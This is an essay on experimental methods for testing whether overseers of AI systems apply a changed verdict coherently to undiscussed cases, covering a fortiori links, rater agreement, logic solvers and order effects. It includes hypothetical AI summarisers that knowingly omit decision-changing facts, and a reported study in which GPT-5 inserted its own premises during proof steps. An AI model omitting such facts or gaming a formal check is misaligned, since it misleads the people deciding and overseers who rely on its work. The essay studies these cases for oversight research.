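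Suppose a system summarises job applications for a hiring panel. It knows that one candidate is pregnant and that the panel would reject her for it, and it leaves the pregnancy out. Both u1 and u2 are present, but here u1, the fact that the panel would change its decision, is a reason to leave the pregnancy out. (The example also refutes the principle that every summary with feature F is unacceptable, which many people would have accepted before seeing it.) One could add a factor for "acceptable", that the panel should not consider pregnancy, and say that it outweighs u1. The particularist replies that nothing has been outweighed, because u1 itself counts towards "acceptable" in this case.

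The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* draws a parallel with ordinary belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue, and no reason to believe it is red. The drug doesn't favour either colour by itself, so it wouldn't appear on a list of factors. The objection therefore threatens even a fortiori items, because Y can pass the set-inclusion test while an unlisted circumstance reverses one of its factors. Particularists hold that other cases can show what to look out for in a new case, but can't establish what must be true of it.

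Generalists, who think that moral reasoning depends on principles, can answer by building the condition into the factor. Then u1 becomes "the missing fact would have changed the decision, and the readers were entitled to take it into account". Dancy objects that the expanded description is no longer a reason and only guarantees that it contains one. He may well be right about the nature of reasons, but the experimenter wants that guarantee. In practice, the experimenter can't be sure of having thought of every condition.

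Another answer is that some factors always count in the same direction. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples concern only non-ultimate reasons, and that it is hard to see how causing suffering to a non-rational being could ever fail to count against an act. Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, discusses a weak particularism on which only some considerations vary in direction. An experimenter might therefore prefer items that depend on harm to items that depend on what would have changed a decision. This helps, but it would exclude most of what overseers of AI systems have to judge.

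It is more practical to use a fortiori pairs from nearly the same setting and to state the particularist's worry as a premise. For the cracked beam, the link is:

1. The school-board summary is unacceptable.
2. Everything that counts against that summary also counts against the beam summary, at least as strongly.
3. Whatever counts in favour of the beam summary also counts in favour of the school-board summary, at least as strongly.
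4. No other difference between the two cases matters.
5. Therefore, the beam summary is unacceptable.

A particularist can accept this argument as valid and deny only that a list of shared features could establish lines 2 to 4 by itself. Keeping the school, the board and the motive the same leaves fewer circumstances that could make a factor count the opposite way, but it can't rule them all out, so the overseer has to say whether she accepts the premises.

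### Asking for a relevant difference

After the overseer gives her verdict but before scoring, the experimenter can ask her whether any difference between the two cases matters. This is fair to both generalists and particularists. According to the entry on particularism, all agree that two cases must differ in some relevant way to deserve different verdicts. They disagree about what the judge must be able to provide. A generalist may demand a principle that separates the cases, a particularist might be content with a reason, and some would let the judge say that there must be a difference without knowing what it is.

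If the overseer says the cases differ, the experimenter should first check whether the feature she names was also present in the discussed case. For example, the overseer can't excuse the beam omission on the ground that the system was thinking of the pupils, because it was also thinking of them when it left out the roof. If she accepts that excuse now, she implies that her verdict on the roof was wrong.

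Other differences are superficial. For example, the overseer may say that the library had asbestos and the school had damp. CATO arranges its factors in a hierarchy, and *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* explains that a party can play down a distinction by substituting one factor for another if both fall under the same more general factor. Damp and asbestos are both dangers to health, so the distinction fails unless she can explain why only damp should count.

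A difference that survives these checks defeats the link, and the experimenter shouldn't score the overseer's unchanged verdict as a failure. Citing it may still be special pleading, since one can always find some difference between two cases. The experimenter can test for this by seeing whether she respects the difference in a further case, as with exemptions from a principle earlier. If she replies that the cases differ but she can't say how, she hasn't accepted line 4, and the experimenter should record her answer separately from plain inconsistency. The experimenter should ask about every pair, including those where her verdict did change, because otherwise only overseers who kept their verdicts can explain themselves.

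### Binding, supporting and merely similar cases

In law, a court must follow a precedent or distinguish it, but only has to consider an analogy. Analogies vary in strength. According to the entry on precedent, if people may lawfully consent to being tattooed, that is a strong argument for letting them consent to decorative branding, whereas boxing is a more remote analogy for sadomasochism. The similarity must also be relevant to the question. Knives are like guns if the question is about weapons, and like teaspoons if it is about cutlery.

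An experimenter can sort probe items by a similar rule. A discussed case is *binding* for a probe item if four conditions hold. The overseer must stand by her new verdict on the discussed case. The item must have every factor in the reason she gave beforehand or, if she gave none, every factor that counted towards her verdict. The item must have no new factor that counts against that verdict, and she must be unable to point to any other difference that matters. Only probe items with a binding case have an entailed verdict, so only they can show that a changed verdict failed to carry over.

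The discussed case is *supporting* if her ground applies to the item but the item also has a new feature that counts against the same verdict, or if one factor in the ground is missing and another supports the verdict in much the same way. A changed verdict on such an item is some evidence that she is extending her reasons, but an unchanged one isn't evidence of incoherence. The case is *merely similar* if it shares a subject or a phrase with the item but not the ground. A changed verdict then suggests that she is reacting to the resemblance.

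For the overseer who objected to knowing omissions, the school-board verdict is binding for the library and hall cases, supporting for the patient's summary, and only similar to the summary with the missing page. For the overseer who objected to the damp, the experimenter has to sort the items again.

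## Agreeing on which links hold

An experimenter who writes a link and checks it alone can easily miss a gap, such as the one in the link to the medical summary. Under that link's principle, a summary is wrong if the author "knowingly leaves out a fact that would change their decision". The factual premises are that the system knew of the complication and that the complication would have changed the patient's decision. Some readers will think the conclusion follows, because the system knew the fact and left it out. Others will take "knowingly" to mean that the author also knew the fact would change the decision. The premises don't include this, so on this reading the conclusion doesn't follow, and an overseer who reads the principle that way can approve of the medical summary without contradicting herself.

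The same problem arises in research on models that answer questions about images. Such a model contradicts itself if it says a horse is white but answers "yes" when asked whether the horse is brown. Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023) point out in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* that earlier methods often assumed the same logical relation between all their pairs of questions. Where that assumption was false, researchers over- or underestimated how consistent the models were.

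### Checking links before the discussion

The experimenter first writes out every premise, even those that seem too obvious to mention, and uses the same words for the same thing throughout. In the medical link, the experimenter could add the premise that the system knew the patient would refuse if he heard of the complication.

Several raters then independently judge whether each link's conclusion must be true if all its premises are. They shouldn't know the overseer's verdicts, because a rater who knows that she approved of the medical summary may look for a way to excuse her or catch her out. A rater who answers "does not follow" should describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) attributes much of its raters' disagreement to how hard it is to imagine a different scenario, and suggests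 letting raters share the ones they thought of. A rater who never considered that a system might not know the patient's wishes will probably see that the conclusion doesn't follow once a colleague describes that case.

Careless raters are a separate problem. To screen them out, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, mixed in examples on which more than 95% of earlier raters had agreed, and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of them right. The experimenter can screen raters of links the same way, using arguments that nobody disputes are valid, such as plain cases of modus ponens, or invalid, such as plain cases of denying the antecedent.

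Many objections will concern the premises rather than the inference. A rater who writes "hardly anyone refuses an operation over a small risk" disputes a fact, and one who writes "it can be kind to leave such things out" disputes the principle. Neither has shown that the link is invalid, which would take a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The experimenter should therefore ask separately whether the rater accepts each premise. If raters dispute a fact, overseers may dispute it too, but rewriting the case will often settle the dispute. The experimenter can't rewrite the principle to satisfy raters, because it is supposed to be the overseer's own.

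If raters do disagree about the logic, the experimenter adds the missing premise or replaces the ambiguous word, and gives the new version to raters who haven't seen the old one. If they disagree too, the experimenter should drop the link. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modernizing Ground Truth* that having raters talk until they agree can force a consensus and erase legitimate ambiguity. If the raters do discuss their answers, the experimenter should at least keep the original ones.

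The links must be final before the discussion. Otherwise the experimenter could see which verdicts changed and keep the links that give the more interesting result. But nobody knows the overseer's reason until the discussion is over. The experimenter can prepare links for each reason that the discussion might plausibly give her, such as knowing omissions or dangers to health, and write down in advance how her answer will determine which links apply. If she gives a reason that nobody foresaw, the experimenter can still write new links, but should have them rated before she sees any probe items and report them separately.

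A dated record helps only if the experimenter couldn't have altered it. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, logged decisions about the analysis before computing the results, but concedes that a log in the author's own repository is weaker evidence than a record held by someone else. One logged rule had its logic backwards, and Choi corrected it after seeing the result. Readers know about the correction because the original rule was on record.

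### What an agreement coefficient can show

Suppose two raters judge 40 links, with these results:

| | Rater B: follows | Rater B: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: follows | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Rater A: does not | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 28 | 12 | 40 |

They agree on 32 of the 40 links, so observed agreement is 0.80. But each of them says "follows" 70% of the time, and two people with that habit would often agree even if they never read the links. Both would say "follows" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the links and "does not" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the raters achieved:

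κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

On a common scale, 0.52 counts as "moderate", though James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that not all researchers accept the scale's thresholds. James also calls for confidence intervals. With 40 links, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.82, which covers poor to excellent agreement.

Kappa also depends on how often the raters say "follows". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two raters each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44, even though these raters agree more often than the two in the table. If both had passed every item, kappa would be undefined. This matters because most links should be valid if the experimenter has written them carefully. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*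 reports the criticism that kappa does not reflect raters' success in recognising that most cases are of one kind. Gwet's AC1, an alternative coefficient, estimates chance agreement differently. For the 40 links in the table, its estimate is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, which gives an AC1 of 0.66. Publishing the whole table is safest, because readers can then calculate either coefficient.

A kappa of 0.52 is evidence that the two raters agree for reasons beyond a shared habit of saying "follows", but it doesn't establish that any particular link holds. Thomas and colleagues recommend using agreement to find out where raters differ, rather than as a pass mark. In the example, the 24 links that both raters accepted are candidates for the test, and the experimenter should read the raters' reasons on the eight they disagreed on. Some of the 24 may still not hold, because raters who agree perfectly can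 share a misconception, such as accepting a link that affirms the consequent.

If the experimenter keeps only those 24 links, the two raters agree on all of them by construction. The experimenter must therefore calculate any agreement coefficient from all 40 links, and would need new raters to test the selected 24.

### Why people disagree about what follows

Research on natural language inference has produced many judgments of this kind. Raters read two sentences and choose "entailment" if the second is true given the first, "contradiction" if it is false, and "neutral" if it could be either. "Entailment" here is looser than logical entailment. A standard definition requires only that a typical reader of the first sentence, using common background knowledge, would infer that the second is most likely true.

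Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested the long-standing assumption that disagreement over these labels is mainly noise, which had led researchers to take a majority vote or an average. They collected 50 ratings for each of about 500 pairs, on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. For 20% of the pairs, the ratings fell into two substantial clusters instead of one. In one such pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. On another set of sentences, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.56 when raters saw a whole paragraph instead of a single sentence, although the extra effort of reading a paragraph may have contributed.

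Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs on which only three of the original five raters had agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of the pairs from one dataset and 32% of those from another. A three-to-two vote is therefore weak evidence of whether a link holds.

These studies showed that disagreement persists, but not how much of it is due to mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 pairs and give a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their reason. Of the 878 different labels, 129 were errors. Removing them raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only labels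 whose reasons convinced most of the other annotators raised it to 0.69.

Some of that rise is automatic, because discarding unpopular labels leaves less to disagree about. But the annotators abandoned about one in nine of their own reasons, which is hard to explain by a difference in interpretation. After the strictest filtering, the pairs still had 1.28 acceptable labels on average, so some disagreement was probably genuine. An experimenter with a month available could use the same two rounds to judge which links hold.

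Annotators can also choose the same label for different reasons, or different labels for the same reason. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts annotators' reasons into those based on the text and those based on knowledge of the world. Two annotators might both observe that the first sentence doesn't mention something, but one would choose "neutral" and the other "contradiction". In one dataset, one annotator relied on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in only 16%. A rater who often relies on such inferences may fill in a link's missing premise without noticing that it is missing.

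Raters can be quite sure of their answers even when they disagree, so asking how confident they are may not identify the doubtful links. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues had five people judge 225 statements, first against a photograph's caption and later against the photograph itself. On captions, their confidence averaged 5.39 out of 6 when they were unanimous and 4.67 when they split three to two. Seeing the photographs, which contained more information than the captions, reduced disagreement on only 63 statements and increased it on 85. The researchers also compared 850 pairs of explanations, and in 157 of them the same person had kept the label but changed the reason. The experimenter should therefore read the raters' reasons even for links that everyone accepts.

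Simplifying the logic probably won't remove most disagreement either. In the 3,113 pairs from Nie and colleagues, Choi found that words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only" explained only 3% to 5% of the variation in how much raters disagreed. The sample contains only pairs that had already divided people, so the figure may differ for ordinary sentences. Still, the result suggests that a word like "knowingly" deserves at least as much attention as the logical form of the link.

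### Who decides a disputed link?

Experts in logic are an obvious choice for a panel because they know the standard fallacies and are practised at spotting ambiguity, but they don't always agree. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers with training in logic checked translations of English sentences into formulas. On the FOLIO dataset, they disagreed about whether the translation was correct in 9.1% of cases, and about whether the English was ambiguous in 10.2%.

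Experts may also share assumptions that the overseer doesn't. A panel of doctors might assume that patients must hear about every serious risk, and so accept a link that depends on this assumption without stating it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the majority label from ordinary raters matched the experts' label on only 69% of the pairs from one dataset. This doesn't show which group was right, but an overseer may well read a sentence as the ordinary raters did. A panel also can't decide whether the overseer accepts the premises.

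A solver is a program that checks formulas. To test a link, someone translates the premises and the conclusion into logical notation, and the solver searches for a way to make all the premises true and the conclusion false. If there is none, the conclusion follows. The solver has no stake in the answer, but its result is only about the formulas. For summaries whose readers must decide something, let:

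- K = the author knew the fact
- O = the author left it out
- D = the fact would have changed the decision
- W = the author knew that it would
- U = the summary is unacceptable

One translator may write the principle as "if K, O and D, then U". Given K, O and D for the medical summary, U follows. Another may write "if K, O, D and W, then U". The solver then finds a counterexample in which K, O and D are true but W and U are false. Both results are correct, but they differ because each translator took a side in the dispute about "knowingly", perhaps without noticing it.

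Cruder mistakes are common. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes a translation that uses both "like" and "likes". A solver treats these as unrelated terms, so a valid argument appears to fail. Brunello and colleagues found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the 275 FOLIO entries they checked. When they ran a solver on the original formulas, its answer differed from the dataset's label 18% of the time. About 2% of cases needed background knowledge that the text didn't state.

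A wrong translation may also produce the expected answer. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) examined 950 translations by language models. For 260 of them, the solver gave the same verdict as it did for the reference translation, although the two translations weren't logically equivalent. So the solver's agreement with the panel doesn't show that a translation is faithful.

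In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 problems and then prove the answers in a separate step. Over three runs, GPT-5 added its own premises during the proof step 107 times, and more than half of these assumed the conclusion. Comparing the two steps can reveal these additions. DeepSeek-R1 instead tended to mistranslate a premise at the start, which is harder to catch. In another part of the study, for example, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

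Two people can translate each link independently and compare the results, as *HyperLogic* (2026) does with two models and expert reviewers. Both translators may still misread a sentence in the same way. A checklist like the one in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) also helps. It covers, for example, whether an implication runs in the right direction and what each "not" applies to.

The solver should also confirm that the premises can all be true together, because contradictory premises entail everything. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, ran a related check on moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, a solver had to confirm that a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 of 185 passed. A language model had written the formulas, though, so passing doesn't prove that the character in the novel couldn't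 have fulfilled both duties.

The overseer knows best which premises she accepts, but she is a much worse judge of whether the conclusion follows from them, especially once she has given a verdict that conflicts with it. She may deny the link to protect that verdict. Even the annotators in the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, who had little at stake, stood by 89% of their own reasons but accepted only 83% of each other's. She may also endorse a bad link because she likes its conclusion. For example, if she already disapproves of the summary with the missing page, she may agree too readily that it violates her principle.

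When she denies a link, the experimenter can ask which premise she rejects, or ask for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If she names a premise, the experimenter can compare her answer with what she said about it earlier. If she names none and can't describe such a case, the experimenter can offer an argument of the same form in which she has no stake: every parcel over 20 kilograms needs two people to lift it, and this one weighs 25. If she accepts that argument but not the medical one, her objection isn't to the logic. She may be protecting her verdict, or she may have an exception in mind that she can't put into words. (Like the questions about the facts, these belong after her verdicts.)

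The fairest arrangement is for the panel to decide, with the solver's help, whether the conclusion follows, and for the overseer to decide which premises she accepts. The panel must approve the translation before anyone relies on the solver. If the solver then finds a counterexample and the panel agrees that it fits the English, the link fails, however many raters accepted it. If the overseer rejects a premise, the link doesn't bind her. An experimenter who suspects her motives should record that in the notes, but the link still doesn't bind her. If she accepts every premise and only denies that the conclusion follows, the link stands.

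### Grading the links that remain in doubt

Raters will still disagree about some links after revision. Before grading such a link, the experimenter should check whether the raters are reading it in two different ways. If they are, it is better to write a separate link for each reading than to average the votes. For example, all the raters may agree that the medical verdict follows on the looser reading of "knowingly" but not on the stricter one. The experimenter then only needs to find out which reading the overseer has in mind.

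For the rest, a rough scale is enough. With ten raters, it could look like this:

| Link strength | Raters who say "follows" | What an unchanged verdict means |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9 or 10, with no accepted counterexample | The changed verdict failed to carry over, if the overseer accepts the premises |
| Weak | 7 or 8, with no accepted counterexample | Some evidence of this, but she may read the link as the dissenters do |
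| None | 6 or fewer, or any accepted counterexample | Nothing; the experimenter drops the item |

The cut-offs are a matter of judgment. A finer scale would be misleading, because if eight out of ten raters accept a link, the share of all similar raters who would accept it could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%.

Link strength measures how surely a conclusion follows from the premises, not how likely the conclusion is to be true. Suppose the overseer holds that summaries with feature F are unacceptable nine times out of ten, and knows only that a particular summary has feature F. All ten raters may agree that the summary is *probably* unacceptable, which makes the link to that conclusion strong. A link to the conclusion "unacceptable", without the "probably", would be invalid. The experimenter should therefore include "probably" in the conclusion before the raters see it, so that link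 strength reflects only doubts about whether the conclusion follows.

The experimenter can later use link strengths as weights in a score, but should also report the results for strong links alone. If overseers appear incoherent only on the weak links, the links themselves may be faulty.

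## Choosing the cases and the order of asking

An overseer who leaves the discussion suspicious of every AI system may call each new summary unacceptable without applying any principle. If the experimenter has collected 20 strong links and they all lead to "unacceptable", the overseer's answers will look perfectly coherent. The set therefore needs cases on which blanket suspicion gives the wrong answer, and the experimenter needs to know roughly how the overseer would have judged each case before the discussion. The questions can also change her mind, so their order matters.

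### What goes into the set

The linked items should vary in how closely they resemble the discussed case. The cracked beam is very similar because it has the same school, board and motive. The library and the hall are less similar, since different people are deciding about different buildings. The patient's summary is about another subject altogether. An even less similar item would be a human solicitor who summarises a lease for a tenant and leaves out a clause that would stop her signing. The principle covers whoever wrote the summary, so it applies to the solicitor unless the overseer has said that she meant only AI systems.

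An overseer who condemns the beam and hall summaries but approves of the solicitor's has carried her changed verdict over to only some of the cases. A weaker link to the solicitor's summary could produce the same pattern, so the experimenter should use equally strong links at every distance. The experimenter can measure distance by asking people who don't know the test's purpose how much each case resembles the discussed one.

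Each near-miss item removes one part of feature F. In the missing-page case, the system didn't know about the roof. In another, it leaves out a dripping tap, which wouldn't have changed anyone's vote. In a third, the summary is for former pupils who are curious about the building but have nothing to decide.

The easiest way to get near misses at every distance is to write each case in two versions. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, used this method to study punishment. In one of their stories, Steve puts a box on a shelf above a colleague. Depending on the version, Steve thinks the shelf will or won't break, and it either breaks or holds. Each participant judged only one version of the story. In the two versions of the hall case, the system could either have read the lease or never have received it. An overseer who saw both versions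 would notice the difference and might guess what the experimenter wanted.

Both versions should present the facts in the same order. When the participants learned of a harmful intention after the outcome, they gave an average of 3.86 punishment tokens out of 6, compared with 3.74 when they learned of it first. The difference is small but easy to avoid.

Some unrelated items should involve AI systems, such as an AI tutor that writes a pupil's essay, and some should not, such as a neighbour who parks across a shared drive. If the overseer's verdict changes on the tutor but not on the neighbour, she has probably become stricter about AI systems in particular.

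Balancing the entailed answers takes more thought, because a principle that only condemns can't entail "acceptable". The playground item helps, since its entailed answer is "no". The experimenter can also test overseers whose verdicts changed in the other direction. Suppose an overseer condemns a summary for omitting the dripping tap, then approves of it because she has accepted that an accurate summary is fine if it includes every fact that could change the decision. That principle leads to "acceptable" on new cases, so a general drift towards strictness would make her less likely to give the entailed answer.

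A set for the overseer who objects to knowing omissions might look like this:

| Kind of item | Number | Example | Answer if the new verdict carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked, near | 3 | Cracked beam | "Unacceptable" |
| Linked, middle | 3 | Hall | "Unacceptable" |
| Linked, far | 3 | Tenant's lease | "Unacceptable" |
| Contrapositive | 3 | Playground | "No, the author can't have left out such a fact" |
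| Near miss | 9, three at each distance | Missing page | Same as before |
| Unrelated | 3 | AI tutor | Same as before |

Suppose the overseer approved all nine linked summaries and all nine near misses before the discussion. If she now condemns all eighteen, she has changed every verdict in both groups, so the difference between the groups' rates of change is zero. It is also zero if she changes nothing. She gets credit only if she changes her verdict on more linked summaries than near misses.

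### Facts that should change and neighbours that should not

Researchers who edit language models use the same pairing. An edit alters a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to one factual question, such as which team an athlete plays for. Answers that depend on the team should then change too, but the athlete's nationality should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures both. The positive ripple rate is the share of linked facts on which the edited model gives the right new answer. The negative ripple rate is the share of facts meant to stay the same that the model got right before the edit and wrong afterwards.

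Five methods for editing GPT-J, an older language model, updated on average 62.5% of the linked facts they should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of the facts they should have left alone. Two of the methods, AlphaEdit and GLAME, updated similar shares of the linked facts, 66.8% and 68.2%. But AlphaEdit disturbed 71.2% of the facts it should have left alone, while GLAME disturbed only 54.5%. A test of linked facts alone would not have shown this difference.

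Disturbance was also more common when the preserved facts lay close to the edited one in the model's internal representations. An experimenter who tests overseers should likewise expect unrelated items to miss some errors that close near misses would catch. (Arguing with an overseer is very different from editing parameters, so the percentages themselves tell us nothing about her.)

### Checking that a case was undiscussed

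A probe item is undiscussed if nobody in the discussion gave or suggested a verdict on it, or on a case that differs from it only in details such as names and places. The principle may come up, and usually has to, but nobody may apply it to the probe item for the overseer. If a debater says "you'd never forgive a surgeon for that", the item about the patient's summary counts as discussed, even though nobody has mentioned an AI system or a patient's file.

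To check for such leaks, the experimenter first lists words that would give each item away, such as "patient", "surgeon" and "side effect", and searches the transcript for them. The search misses phrases like "someone about to go under the knife", so two people who don't know the overseer's later verdicts should also read the transcript alongside the list of items. For each item, they copy out any passage that gives or suggests a verdict, or write "none". They need to quote a passage because anyone who reads the discussion can infer verdicts on the linked items, and a reader might mistake that inference for a leak.

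An item also counts as leaked if the overseer brings it up herself. If she says that the omission reminds her of what a hospital did to her father, she may have drawn the inference on her own, but the debaters could then encourage or correct her. The experimenter could forbid analogies, but this would change the kind of discussion being studied. It is better to prepare spare items of each kind and replace the leaked ones by a rule written in advance.

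Leaked items are still worth asking about if the experimenter reports them separately. An overseer who changes her verdict on the leaked items but not on the others may only be repeating what she heard. If the overseer is a model, the experimenter should also write new items, because the model may have seen published ones in training.

### Finding out the earlier verdict

Entailed cases, like near misses, need a verdict from before the discussion. An overseer may have disapproved of the patient's summary all along, and if so, nothing has carried over when she condemns it afterward.

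Asking beforehand is the most direct method, and the only one that records each overseer's earlier verdict on each item. Its main weakness is that overseers may remember their earlier answers. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) warn that people influenced by their earlier answers may answer too consistently, which leads researchers to underestimate change. An overseer who remembers approving of the patient's summary may approve again just to avoid contradicting herself. She may also think about the patient during the discussion, in which case she has considered the item even though nobody discussed it aloud.

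These worries may be exaggerated. The survey organisation NORC found that experience of taking surveys had at most minor effects on its own panel's answers. But it adds that such effects probably arise only in certain situations, such as repeated measures over time, which a baseline involves.

With parallel sets, the overseer never sees the same item twice. The experimenter writes two cases for each link, such as the hall for language classes and a garage that a food bank wants to rent. Half the overseers judge the hall before the discussion and the garage after it, and the other half do the reverse, so any difference in how harshly people judge the two cases cancels out on average. But the experimenter can't be sure how a particular overseer would have judged their second case before the discussion. The experimenter should at least check that people who have heard no discussion judge the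 two cases alike.

With a control group, the experimenter doesn't need to ask anyone for verdicts beforehand. Suppose the experimenter randomly assigns 100 overseers to discuss the school-board summary and 100 to discuss an unrelated case for the same length of time. Afterwards, the first group condemns 50% of the linked summaries and the control group condemns 30%, so the discussion raised the figure by 20 percentage points.

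If the discussion changed the school-board verdict of only half the first group and had no effect on the others' verdicts, the average rise among those it changed was 20 / 0.5 = 40 points. Comparing only those people with the whole control group would be a mistake, because they may have been quicker to condemn from the start. This method can't identify which individuals changed their verdicts on which items.

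To judge one particular overseer, the experimenter has to ask her something beforehand, and parallel sets of cases are usually the best compromise. The experimenter still needs a control group to measure the effect of the questions themselves.

### When the questions create the coherence

In 1960 the psychologist William McGuire suggested that people often hold inconsistent beliefs because they have never thought about them together. Asking about those beliefs close together should draw attention to the inconsistency and lead people to remove it. McGuire called this the Socratic effect. Wyer and Albarracin (2005), in *Belief formation, organization, and change*, describe how later researchers tested it by comparing people's probabilities with an equation:

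P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not-A) × P(C given not-A)

Let A be "the patient's summary has feature F" and C be "it is unacceptable". Suppose the overseer gives A a probability of 0.9, C given A a probability of 0.9, and C given not-A a probability of 0.2. Her probability for C should be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. If she says 0.5, she is off by 0.33, which is large because people's answers typically fit the equation to within 0.05.

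Rosen and Wyer (1972) asked people for such probabilities in two sessions a week apart, and their answers fitted the equation better the second time. Wyer and Albarracin take the Socratic effect to suggest that drawing attention to what people already know can change their beliefs without new information. An experimenter who asks about the principle and the probe items both before and after a discussion may therefore credit the discussion with coherence that came from asking the questions.

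Question order also matters. Henninger and Wyer (1976) found the improvement only when people stated their belief in the conclusion before their beliefs in the premises. When the premises came first, people's answers were already consistent in the first session and didn't improve. One explanation is that people adjust a conclusion to fit premises they have just considered, but find it harder to adjust premises to fit a conclusion.

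An overseer who states her reason right after the discussion has a premise in mind just before the probe items, so half the overseers should give their reason after those items. The experimenter should also mix the items so that related ones are separated, since people are more coherent when related statements appear together as an argument.

But people don't always notice when they have expressed inconsistent beliefs. Bascandziev, in *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, studied 575 people whose answers to thought experiments conflicted with their earlier beliefs. They didn't revise those beliefs on their own, but they did when the researcher asked them to reason about the implications or showed them the inference. Rosen and Wyer's participants may have needed no such prompt because the questions set out every part of the argument. An experimenter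 who asks "does this follow from your principle?" before the overseer gives her last verdict is in effect teaching her the answer.

The effect may not be universal either. In unpublished data, Norenzayan and Kim (2000) found it among Western participants but not among Asians. Wyer and Albarracin attribute this to a less analytic style of thinking in the East, but that explanation now looks doubtful because the evidence for such a divide is unclear, according to the University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026). Doubt about the explanation doesn't refute the original finding, but an experimenter shouldn't assume that overseers from any country will not show the effect.

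To measure the effect of asking, the experimenter can use four groups, with and without baseline questions and with and without the discussion. Suppose they condemn these shares of the linked summaries afterwards:

| | No discussion of the school-board case | Discussion of the school-board case |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline questions | 30% | 50% |
| Baseline questions | 35% | 70% |

The questions alone add 5 points. The discussion adds 20 points without the questions and 35 with them, so the questions also make the discussion more effective. The 20-point figure is the better estimate of the discussion's effect in ordinary use, where nobody asks an overseer about patients and leases before she judges a school-board summary.

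### When one case changes the verdict on the next

Judging one case can affect how people judge the next, even if nobody asks them about premises. The best-known examples come from two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it only by pushing a large man into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man. Leloup and colleagues report that, across many studies, people approve less of Switch if they have just judged Push, but judging Switch first doesn't affect their verdict on Push.

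The effect of order is modest. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented Push and Switch dilemmas in random order, and people who read Push first rated Switch about half a point worse on a seven-point scale. Rehren and Blunden (2024) point out in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that this is less than a tenth of the scale.

Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, found larger effects when people played the part of judges or jurors. In their first study, 199 people considered whether a patient could lawfully end his life in hospital so that others could receive his organs. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and depression in the other. People who judged the multiple sclerosis case first rated the request 57.9 out of 100 for acceptability, and 62% granted it. People who judged it after the depression case rated it 43.4, and 39% granted it. Ratings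 of the depression case didn't change significantly with the order.

In their second study, verdicts moved the opposite way. Shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a crewmate, either a sleeping apprentice or a captain who had lost a fair draw. People found killing the captain easier to excuse. Those who judged the captain case first were harsher about the apprentice case, rating the killers' defence 36.2 out of 100 for reasonableness instead of 51.5. A third study, with 300 people, confirmed this. Of those who judged only the apprentice case, 71% convicted, compared with 92% of those who had judged the captain case first.

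The philosophers Campbell and Kumar see the trolley results as evidence of consistency reasoning, in which people notice that two cases don't differ in any way that matters and revise the verdict they hold less firmly. This would also explain why only one verdict changes. Rehren and Blunden reply that the studies never measured such reasoning and that other explanations fit as well. People may learn something from Push that changes how they see Switch, or they may carry over a striking causal structure from one dilemma to the next. Leloup and colleagues describe another proposal, that a clear case affects an ambiguous one but not vice versa.

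The shipwreck results count against the idea that people simply try to make their verdicts match. People may still be consistent in a broader sense, because someone who has just seen a fair draw may realise that fairness matters and apply this to the apprentice. Troop and Lagnado tested a version of this explanation by having a prosecutor mention that the sailors could have drawn lots. The conviction rate was 75% with the remark and 71% without it, which was not a significant difference. In a later study, a vivid account of a real shipwreck raised the share of people who thought of a fairer procedure from 9% to 37%, but convictions rose only from 63% to 68%, which could easily be chance. Group discussion also made no difference.

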